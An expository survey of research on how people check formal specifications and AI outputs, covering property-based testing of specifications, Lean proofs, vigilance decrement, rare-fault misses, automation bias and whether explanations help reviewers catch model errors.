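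Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 students near the end of a course on Z in *Formal Specification Comprehension*. The students correctly answered 89% of the questions about symbols and 79% of those about "if–then" statements, but only 66% when one such statement contained another. They did worst, at 63%, on operations whose specification did not cover every situation. The engineer's rule about the flag has the same kind of gap, since it does not restrict what happens after step 10.

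### Expertise and artificial tasks

Defenders of formal specifications can reply that nobody would ask novices to check a real one. The evidence partly supports this reply, because expertise helps. The researchers who took part in Greenman and colleagues' study made fewer mistakes than the students on every task. In Vinter and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their own expertise higher tended to answer more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.45). Vinter and colleagues also built a statistical model that predicts a person's chance of answering a question correctly. For the type of question about the reactor, the model's published coefficients imply a 92% chance for an expert with realistic material and a 43% chance for a novice with abstract material.

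But those are single steps of reasoning. When Siu and colleagues asked people to judge everything a rule permitted, familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with their scores (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were highly confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity, though only seven of their participants rated their own familiarity above the midpoint of the scale.

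Errors also add up across formulas. If a reader understands each formula correctly 85% of the time, as the researchers did when translating into English, and the mistakes are independent, they have about a 20% chance of reading ten formulas without an error. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had tripped people up before, so readers probably do better on ordinary formulas. Even at 97% per formula, the chance of reading all ten correctly is about 74%.

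The games were artificial too, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that their 45% would hold for real robots. A professional would know the equipment, take longer and ask colleagues. But Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rules in the experiment were no longer than a paragraph, far shorter than those of any real system. Participants also knew exactly what counted as winning, whereas someone judging whether a delivery robot is "safe around cyclists" must first decide what that means.

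More importantly, the games are also unrealistic because the conditions for winning were exact. Software could have searched for a losing path without human help. When people can state their goal precisely, they should let a machine compare it with the rule. Human judgement is needed for goals that nobody has managed to write down, and neither experiment tested those.

### Examples and counterexamples

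In Greenman and colleagues' study, people did best when they judged one concrete sequence of events. That suggests dividing the work differently, with software finding behaviour that the specification permits and a person judging whether it is acceptable. Almost anyone shown a robot colliding with its opponent at step 12 would reject the flag rule.

It matters a lot who chooses the examples. Participants in Hurley and colleagues' study chose their own, which may have focused their attention on only some of the paths that a rule allowed. The researchers suggest that software could look for edge cases instead, such as paths that only just satisfy the rule. Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, to counter the tendency to say yes. Neither study tested these ideas, so we don't know how much they would help.

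### Testing a specification automatically

People can find some faults in a specification without reading it. A specification often has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the output. A precondition that is too strong excludes inputs that matter, and a postcondition that is too weak accepts wrong outputs.

For a program that sorts a list of numbers, a postcondition that only requires the output to be in ascending order is too weak. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, and a machine would prove that program correct. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

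Property-based testing can expose this kind of gap. Programmers have used it for about 25 years to test programs. Software generates many inputs and checks whether some property holds for each. To test a specification, the software can also generate wrong outputs. For the input 3, 1, 2, the only correct output is 1, 2, 3. If the specification also accepts an empty list or 1, 1, 1, it is too weak.

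*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that this approach found overly loose specifications in about 10% of cases in leading benchmarks for verified code generation. These benchmarks require AI systems to write programs and prove them correct. According to the blog's announcement of the post, people had written and published those specifications, so experts had missed the gaps.

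A related method tests a specification with small proofs. Microsoft Research's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) starts from the idea that a specification should let people prove that the program is correct and also prove things about other programs that use it. For instance, one could try to prove from the specification alone that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. This is impossible with the weak postcondition, because an empty list would also satisfy it. Microsoft Research used such tests to find and automatically repair gaps in specifications that AI agents had written for the algorithms in a standard textbook.

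Both methods need some knowledge of the right answer, if only for a few small cases, and they can miss faults that those cases do not reveal. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems, gives an idea of how many. Each problem has an English description and a specification written by a person. Property-based testing flagged 18 of the specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined the benchmark more thoroughly and judged 80 of them to be wrong. Even if all 18 are among those 80, the tests caught fewer than a quarter of the wrong specifications.

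### What remains to check after a proof passes Lean

CLEVER's specifications are written in Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's checker confirms mechanically that each step of a proof follows from the ones before. If an AI-written proof passes, a reader can trust the reasoning without following it, however long it is.

The reader still has to check what has been proved, including the final statement, every definition it relies on, and any unproved assumptions. Lean lets an author add assumptions as axioms, and it has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. Software can search for both, as Sosso and colleagues' software did. Someone who understands the subject has to judge whether the statement and definitions mean what they should.

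A Lean disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous conjecture in optimization, illustrates what a reader has to check. The conjecture is about polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. According to the conjecture, a single polynomial formula, based on the number of faces and dimensions, limits the number of steps needed to walk along the edges of any polyhedron from one corner to another.

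Disproving the conjecture requires showing that *for every* polynomial *there is* a polyhedron that exceeds the limit. A theorem that some polyhedron exceeds one particular limit would look similar in Lean and pass Lean's check just as easily, but mathematicians have known since 2010 that the simplest proposed limit, the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, fails. The definitions matter as much. If the Lean definition of an edge left out some real edges, routes would seem longer than they are, and the theorem would not be about polyhedra. Checking these points takes a mathematician far less time than checking a long proof, and because the conjecture is famous, many people know exactly what it should say.

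Specifications for ordinary software rarely get that much attention. Sosso and colleagues had three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, write their own Lean specification for each CLEVER problem from the English description. The agents then tried to prove that theirs was logically equivalent to the benchmark's. When the proof failed, they had to say whether one of the specifications was wrong and support their answer with an argument or a counterexample. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every fault reported in their specifications.

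The agents had little trouble with the proofs. In the original evaluation of CLEVER, AI systems completed at most 1 of the 161 problems from start to finish. The best of the new agents completed 59 by the same standard, and up to 96% of the problems whose given parts were sound. However, two specifications can agree even when both are wrong. If both are impossible to satisfy, like the formula for the red light, they are logically equivalent and the comparison succeeds.

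AI systems can therefore find many faults in specifications that people have written and approved. For 13 further problems, though, Sosso and colleagues found that the agents' specification and the benchmark's were different but equally defensible readings of the English, so the agents could not resolve the disagreement. For example, a description might ask for the largest number in a list without defining the result for an empty list. One specification could require zero and another an error message, and a program could provably meet either. Somebody has to ask the program's users which one they want.

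## Watching an automatic system that is usually right

People who read a program or a specification look for all the faults themselves. In a growing number of jobs, though, a machine does the work and a person watches, ready to step in if it goes wrong. Pilots do this with an autopilot, and drivers with a car that steers itself. Radiologists do much the same, one case at a time, when they read scans that software has already marked.

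Because the machine is usually right, watching it looks easy but is hard to do well. Attention drifts when nothing happens for a long time, and people who seldom see a fault become less ready to report one. When a machine offers an answer, people often accept it instead of checking for themselves.

### Attention over a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. In his test, described in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. It may come even sooner. *Underload on the Road*, which deals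 with partly automated driving, puts most of the decline in the first 15 minutes.

Researchers still disagree about why people get worse at watching over time. One theory is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. This fits the findings that more demanding watches tend to produce larger declines in performance and that lack of sleep makes the declines worse. A rival theory is that watching is so dull that people's minds wander, which fits the finding that people do better when the task is more varied or engaging. Both could be true. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues discuss, performance fell under light and heavy mental loads but held up under a moderate one, although this result does not always replicate. A newer theory is that the supply of attention stays constant but people gradually lose control over where it goes.

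People may also see faults as well as before but want more evidence before they report them. One analysis linked the decrement to this more cautious criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. Later studies using the same method found that only the criterion and the lapses reliably predicted it. If that is right, watchers half noticed some of the faults missed late in a shift but did not report them.

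The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that laboratory experiments create the decrement by forcing people to watch something that does not matter to them. In a study of mammography (X-ray screening for breast cancer), sensitivity did not fall over time. But drivers of automated cars become worse at detecting critical events, and similar declines appear in surveillance and military monitoring. The familiar curve is also an average that few individuals follow closely, so it does not show that everyone is safe for half an hour and unsafe afterwards.

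People do better at a vigilance task when they control its pace, and rest breaks also help. A double jump in Mackworth's test is gone in a moment, while an AI system's written answer stays on the screen until somebody accepts or rejects it. Mackworth's results therefore apply most directly to live monitoring, and less to working through a queue of outputs.

### Rare faults

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they have plenty of time to look. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search pictures for a target. As *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for road hazards, weapons in luggage and signs of cancer.

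The main cause seems to be a shift in the criterion. People who rarely find a target become less willing to call an ambiguous item one, and they stop searching sooner. This is sensible unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as it is in cancer screening.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether specialists show the effect in their real work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half of the scans showed cancer.

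| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and each of the other 8 was found by at least one of them, so the scans held enough information to detect all 15.

The signal detection criterion c is about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, so the radiologists let more doubtful scans pass in the clinic. Sensitivity also looks lower there, with a d′ of about 1.4 against 1.8, but that difference is less certain because the false alarm rates did not differ significantly. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity was not the only thing that changed. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since people would presumably try harder for what they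 believed were real patients.

Without feedback, rarity can push the criterion the other way, so that people say "yes" to more ambiguous cases. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots between blue and purple and asked whether each was blue. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people who were told after each answer whether they had been right called fewer ambiguous dots blue, while people who weren't told called more of them blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback draws people's attention to their false alarms, while people without it notice only that they are saying "yes" less often, and compensate by saying it more.

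Most people who oversee automatic systems get little feedback, but that doesn't necessarily make them too suspicious. Participants in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) got no feedback either, and they still missed more targets when targets were rare. The task may explain why this result differs from the one with single dots. A single dot is in plain view, while these participants had to find a T among 15 L shapes, and people can miss a target in a search by not looking at it.

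The same experiment connects rarity with boredom. The 60 participants each completed about 1,420 searches, with targets in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind-wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct influence, because the statistical models that left it out did only slightly better than those that included it. The results also depend on people's own reports of whether their minds had wandered.

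A particular kind of fault can be rare even when faults in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on data from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A person who catches an AI system's common mistakes may therefore be poor at catching its rare ones.

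### Missed events and wrong advice

An automatic aid often helps a person look for faults, and this changes what the person does. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid did not point it out. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's advice even though other available evidence shows that it is wrong.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right and always in view. The students without the computer did better on the events it got wrong. Those with it missed events it failed to announce, and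 they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted the instruments and their own training.

Both groups faced the same events, so the aid, rather than ordinary inattention, must have caused the difference in missed events. According to *Automation*, a report on this research, people who had the aid did perform modestly better on the events it handled correctly. Whether such an aid does more good than harm therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious each failure is.

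Complacency, or checking an automatic system less than one should, is related to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. They concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, that practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

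Their explanation, that both problems stem from attention, makes it easier to see why expertise helps so little. An expert can judge an instrument reading better than a novice, but only after looking at it, and years with a reliable system teach people that looking is usually a waste of time. Among pilots, more experience has even been associated with more omission errors.

People who do check may still make mistakes. Some check only part of the evidence, some see that it contradicts the system but discount it, and others look directly at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Telling people to check more carefully might help with incomplete checks, but it probably wouldn't help someone who believes they have already checked.

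The evidence on training is less bleak than the review's conclusion. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a trained person can question a wrong recommendation but has nothing to question when the aid misses a problem and stays silent. In the same study, two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Warnings may help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of the people warned that the AI could be wrong later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others.

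Making people answerable for their work has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some professional pilots flying simulated flights that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" evidence that had not been there. An overseer's sincere account of having checked something is therefore weak evidence that they did.

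### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

A person who notices a fault may then have to take over from the system. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described how difficult this is.

She starts with the designers, who automate a job because they regard people as unreliable. They leave the operator with the parts they did not know how to automate, and they also ask the operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

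Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, and people keep a skill by using it. An operator who once ran the plant by hand becomes rusty after a few years of watching, and the next generation of operators may never acquire the skill. A person in control also keeps track of what the plant is doing from minute to minute, while someone who has only been watching must work this out after the alarm sounds.

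The operator usually has to step in when something unusual has happened. Doing so requires more skill than the old job did, with less time to think. Automation also takes away the practice the operator needs for this one remaining task. Adding an alarm does not solve the problem, because somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

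Bainbridge's argument gives no figures for how fast skills fade or how many accidents result, but medical research has begun to supply some. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Still, the drop is what Bainbridge's argument would predict, and it appeared within months.

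The argument applies less when the person only has to reject an output and never has to do the work. A clerk can refuse a suspicious payment without knowing how to run the payment system. But the clerk still needs to recognise that the payment is suspicious, and that ability may also fade without practice.

### Radiologists and teachers given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured how much wrong advice misleads specialists. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

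| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the advice was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. The gap between the columns includes both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice, so it overstates the harm.

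Another experiment with radiologists seems to show the opposite. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same patient.

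The two findings are compatible. Anyone who gives any weight to advice will sometimes follow it into a mistake, and someone who trusted a highly reliable system as much as it deserved would follow most of its mistakes. So if people make many errors when the AI is wrong, that does not prove they trust it too much. Judging that also requires counting how often they reject its advice when it is right.

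*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated the effect of labelling advice as AI-generated from the effect of the advice itself. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five answers were correct. Four were correct in the harshly marked version, so the fair mark was 8, and only one was correct in the leniently marked version, so the fair mark was 2. Each teacher read that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, chosen at random, and then gave their own mark.

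| Version | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

In the harsh version, teachers who thought the mark came from an AI system ended up further from the fair mark. The widely reported figure of 22% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for teachers' characteristics, in which the difference is 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. In the lenient version there was no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.3 points in either direction.

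Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary of the study from Megalokonomou's university, says teachers were less likely to correct the error. But the experiment measured how far the final marks were from the fair one, so more teachers may have left the 5 alone, or they may have raised it by less.

The label also mattered less than the headlines suggest. Teachers who believed a colleague had given the harsh mark still gave marks that differed from the fair one by 1.38 points on average, even with the correct answers listed in front of them. Seeing a mark already on the page probably caused much of this error, but the size of that effect is unknown because no group marked the exercise without seeing one.

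Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is shaky, because teachers rated the AI grader's ability below a human colleague's in both versions, and they gave these ratings only after choosing their marks. The effect was significant among younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers but not among the others, though the researchers advise caution about comparing the groups. The teachers had nothing at stake beyond a €0.50 donation to charity, and the exercise was much easier to mark than a real essay.

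### When people trust a system too little

Much evidence also shows the opposite problem, that people rely too little on automatic systems. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money depending on accuracy. People who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites a similar 2003 finding by Dzindolet and colleagues, that people quickly lose trust in an automated aid after seeing it err. Explaining why the aid made errors restored people's trust in it and reliance on it, which is an improvement only if the aid is reliable enough to justify them.

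People are likely to become complacent about an automatic system when its errors are rare or hard to see, checking takes effort, and they have other work to do. They are likely to become averse to it when they see its errors plainly and have an alternative, such as their own judgement. The same person can go from complacency to aversion, because a failure changes behaviour more than a success does. A clerk may approve a system's outputs for a year without much thought, and then distrust all of them after one embarrassing mistake.

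You can't reliably tell which problem people have from what they say about AI. The Greek teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, yet they deferred more to a harsh mark from AI than to one from a colleague.

Some reliance is also reasonable. Suppose a system errs once in 200 cases, a careful check costs $5 of a reviewer's time, and the check catches 60% of errors. Each check then has a 0.3% chance of catching an error, so it is worth making only if a missed error would cost more than about $1,670. A reviewer who skips the check when less is at stake saves money, but should start checking if the system becomes less reliable. A reviewer is complacent if they skip checks that are worth making or fail to notice that the system has changed.

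### How a manager would notice complacency

Response times are the easiest evidence to collect. If the document that would expose an error takes a minute to read, someone who approves after eight seconds has not read it. Comparing easy and difficult cases also helps, because someone who is checking should take longer over the difficult ones. People who gradually speed up may have stopped reading, as happens with permission prompts that appear all day, but they may also have become faster with practice. Long response times don't prove that people are checking carefully either. In Dewis and colleagues' experiment, people whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to decide that there was no target.

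Override rates, the share of outputs that a person changes or rejects, mean little without knowing how often the system is wrong, which an independent audit of a random sample can estimate. If the system errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer overrides 1%, the reviewer catches at most a fifth of the errors. If the reviewer overrides 10%, at least half of the overrides are mistakes, which suggests aversion. The size of each correction also matters. A teacher who raised the harsh mark from 5 to 6 would count as having overridden the AI, although the fair mark was 8.

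A manager can measure a checker's hit rate directly by planting faults, provided the faults stay rare. Evans and colleagues' radiologists caught 88% of the cancers in the laboratory, where cancers were common, and 70% in the clinic, where they were rare. A test session full of faults would therefore have overstated their hit rate in the clinic. But when planted faults are rare, it takes a long time to collect enough results for a precise estimate. After 30 planted faults, a measured hit rate of 70% still has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

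The planted errors should include both problems the system fails to flag and wrong recommendations, because a team can be good at catching one kind and poor at catching the other. It also helps to record when each miss occurred. Misses that cluster late in a shift suggest a vigilance decrement, while misses spread evenly across the day are more likely to come from errors being rare or from trust in the system.

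## Using explanations to judge a model's individual outputs

A doctor or loan officer who receives a model's answer has to accept it or overrule it. Many systems show an explanation beside the answer, such as a feature attribution, a heatmap over a scan or a few paragraphs of reasoning. In most experiments, poor explanations have not alerted people to wrong answers as hoped, and in some of them explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Explanations do help when they make an answer much quicker to verify.

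### When overruling a model improves accuracy

Suppose a model is right with probability a. A person reviews its outputs, wrongly overrules a share f of the correct ones and fixes a share h of the wrong ones. Together, the person and the model are right with probability

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The first term covers the correct outputs that the person leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong outputs that the person puts right. Accepting everything would give an accuracy of a, so the review improves accuracy only if

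(1 − a)h > a·f

h must be more than 4 times f if the model is right 80% of the time, and more than 19 times f if it is right 95% of the time.

Suppose a reviewer overrules 5% of correct outputs and fixes 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs from a model that is 80% accurate, the reviewer spoils 40 and fixes 60, so accuracy rises to 82%. With a model that is 95% accurate, the same reviewer spoils about 48 and fixes 15, so review lowers accuracy to about 92% even though the reviewer is just as skilled.

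The formula assumes that every correct output the person overrules becomes wrong, which is true when the person replaces the only right answer with a different one. If overruling means asking a colleague to look again, some correct answers will be kept, and the main loss is time. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, so a hospital that considers missed cancers worse than needless tests might reasonably accept lower overall accuracy.

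If the person acts on every suspicion, f is the false alarm rate. But h is not the hit rate, because fixing a wrong output requires both noticing that it is wrong and finding the right answer. Noticing the error is enough to correct the answer to a yes-or-no question, but usually not to correct a medical diagnosis.

The formula also shows how an explanation can seem to help when it only makes people more trusting. Suppose one lowers f from 5% to 1% and h from 30% to 10%. With the 95% model, accuracy rises from about 92% to about 94.5%, but the reviewer fixes only a third as many errors, and accepting every output unread would still be slightly more accurate. A researcher who compared only the two accuracy figures would conclude that the explanation had helped.

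### Explanations and acceptance

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight earlier studies in which explanations had appeared to help, but people with a model's help did not do better than the model alone in any of them. They therefore chose tasks for their own experiment at which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that had most influenced the answer.

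On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%, and those who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%. By the formula, they must have fixed at least 31% of the model's errors. But people who also saw an explanation scored 88%, and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

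The book reviews were an exception, where people who saw an explanation did about 5% better when the model was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the model's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught people to rely on the model less.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. Some participants saw explanations written by a human expert, which also gave the case for the other answer when the model's confidence was low. On the beer reviews, 70% of these participants called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but their accuracy was not significantly higher. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they like the explanations will therefore learn little about whether the explanations improve accuracy.

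### Explanations that distract

An explanation can also draw attention away from the case being judged. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people, over four experiments, to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some people saw how the model worked. In the New York version, it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predictions but not how the model made them.

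People who saw a formula with two factors were better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than people who could not, even though the screen showed the cause of the error, the large sum the model added for each bathroom.

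The result held up in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. In a later experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared among people who saw a notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers overloaded people, so they overlooked what was odd about the apartment. The disadvantage was also absent when people estimated the prices themselves before they saw the model.

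The participants were members of the public using one very simple model, and the effect was clear only for very strange apartments. The researchers chose these apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. Transparency therefore helped them find a fault in the model as a whole, though it did not help participants judge individual prices.

### Clinicians and biased models

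In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without a model's help, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from models that the researchers had biased on purpose. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

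| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians were 2.3 points more accurate when they saw the heatmaps, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit. Even a benefit of 7.2 points, though, would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

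The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of these models, which predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Clinicians need to know how to read a heatmap to recognize that a highlighted bone is suspicious. Even then, the heatmap shows only that the model's prediction had a poor basis. The patient may have pneumonia anyway, so the clinician still has to make the diagnosis.

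Heatmaps from a good model have not added much either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not significant.

### Results across 106 experiments

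These experiments are fairly typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI system's help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither an explanation from the system nor a display of its confidence made a significant difference.

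What mattered was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both. When the system was better, adding a person made the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
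| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

By the formula, the group working on the birds must have fixed at least 63% of the system's errors. The group working on the hotel reviews must have overruled at least 5% of the system's correct answers, and fixed too few errors to make up for it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

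Results varied widely around the average, and most of the experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. They also predate current language models, which can give a different kind of explanation.

### Explanations that make an answer quicker to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. On this view, it matters little whether the explanation correctly describes how the model reached that answer.

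Suppose a person asks a model whether there is a way through a large maze. If the model answers only "yes", the person must trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much faster than solving the maze. Computer science has many problems like this, where finding a solution may take an enormous amount of work but checking a proposed one is quick.

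Small changes to the question can remove the benefit. If the question is which of three exits is *nearest*, the explanation has to show the shortest path to each exit, because a path to the recommended one doesn't rule out that another is nearer. An explanation may also be able to verify only one of the possible answers. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that it has none.

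The same kind of explanation can work for one task and fail for another. If a model answers a question about a person's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that states it, the reader can check the answer quickly. If the model classifies a film review as positive and highlights three phrases of praise, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to check whether it is positive overall.

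Fok and Weld applied their theory to 29 published comparisons. In 5 of them, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all 5 the person and the model together did better than either alone. The same was true in 3 of the other 24, but in those 3 people did as well when they saw only the model's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because the results were already published and Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification.

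Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people said which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. When the system was wrong, the path it highlighted went through a wall.

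The highlighted path reduced overreliance (accepting wrong answers) in the largest mazes, where following a path is far easier than finding one, but not in small and medium mazes. People who instead got written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves, accepted about as many wrong answers as people with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent, which suggests that they were choosing whether to rely on the system and were not simply unable to resist its advice.

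In one version, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, and it's an unusual case. Software that can mark an illegal step can also reject the answer without a person's help. Every wrong answer in these experiments came with a visibly wrong path, but Fok and Weld point out that real models often make a bad decision for a believable reason.

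People who know little about a subject find a believable reason especially hard to resist. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove within a formal framework that an explanation derived only from the model cannot help people recognise the model's errors unless they have some relevant knowledge of the task. The explanation describes the model, so a person needs to know something about the world to see where the model is wrong. In their experiments, people agreed with the model more often when the researchers removed the clues that let participants apply their own knowledge.

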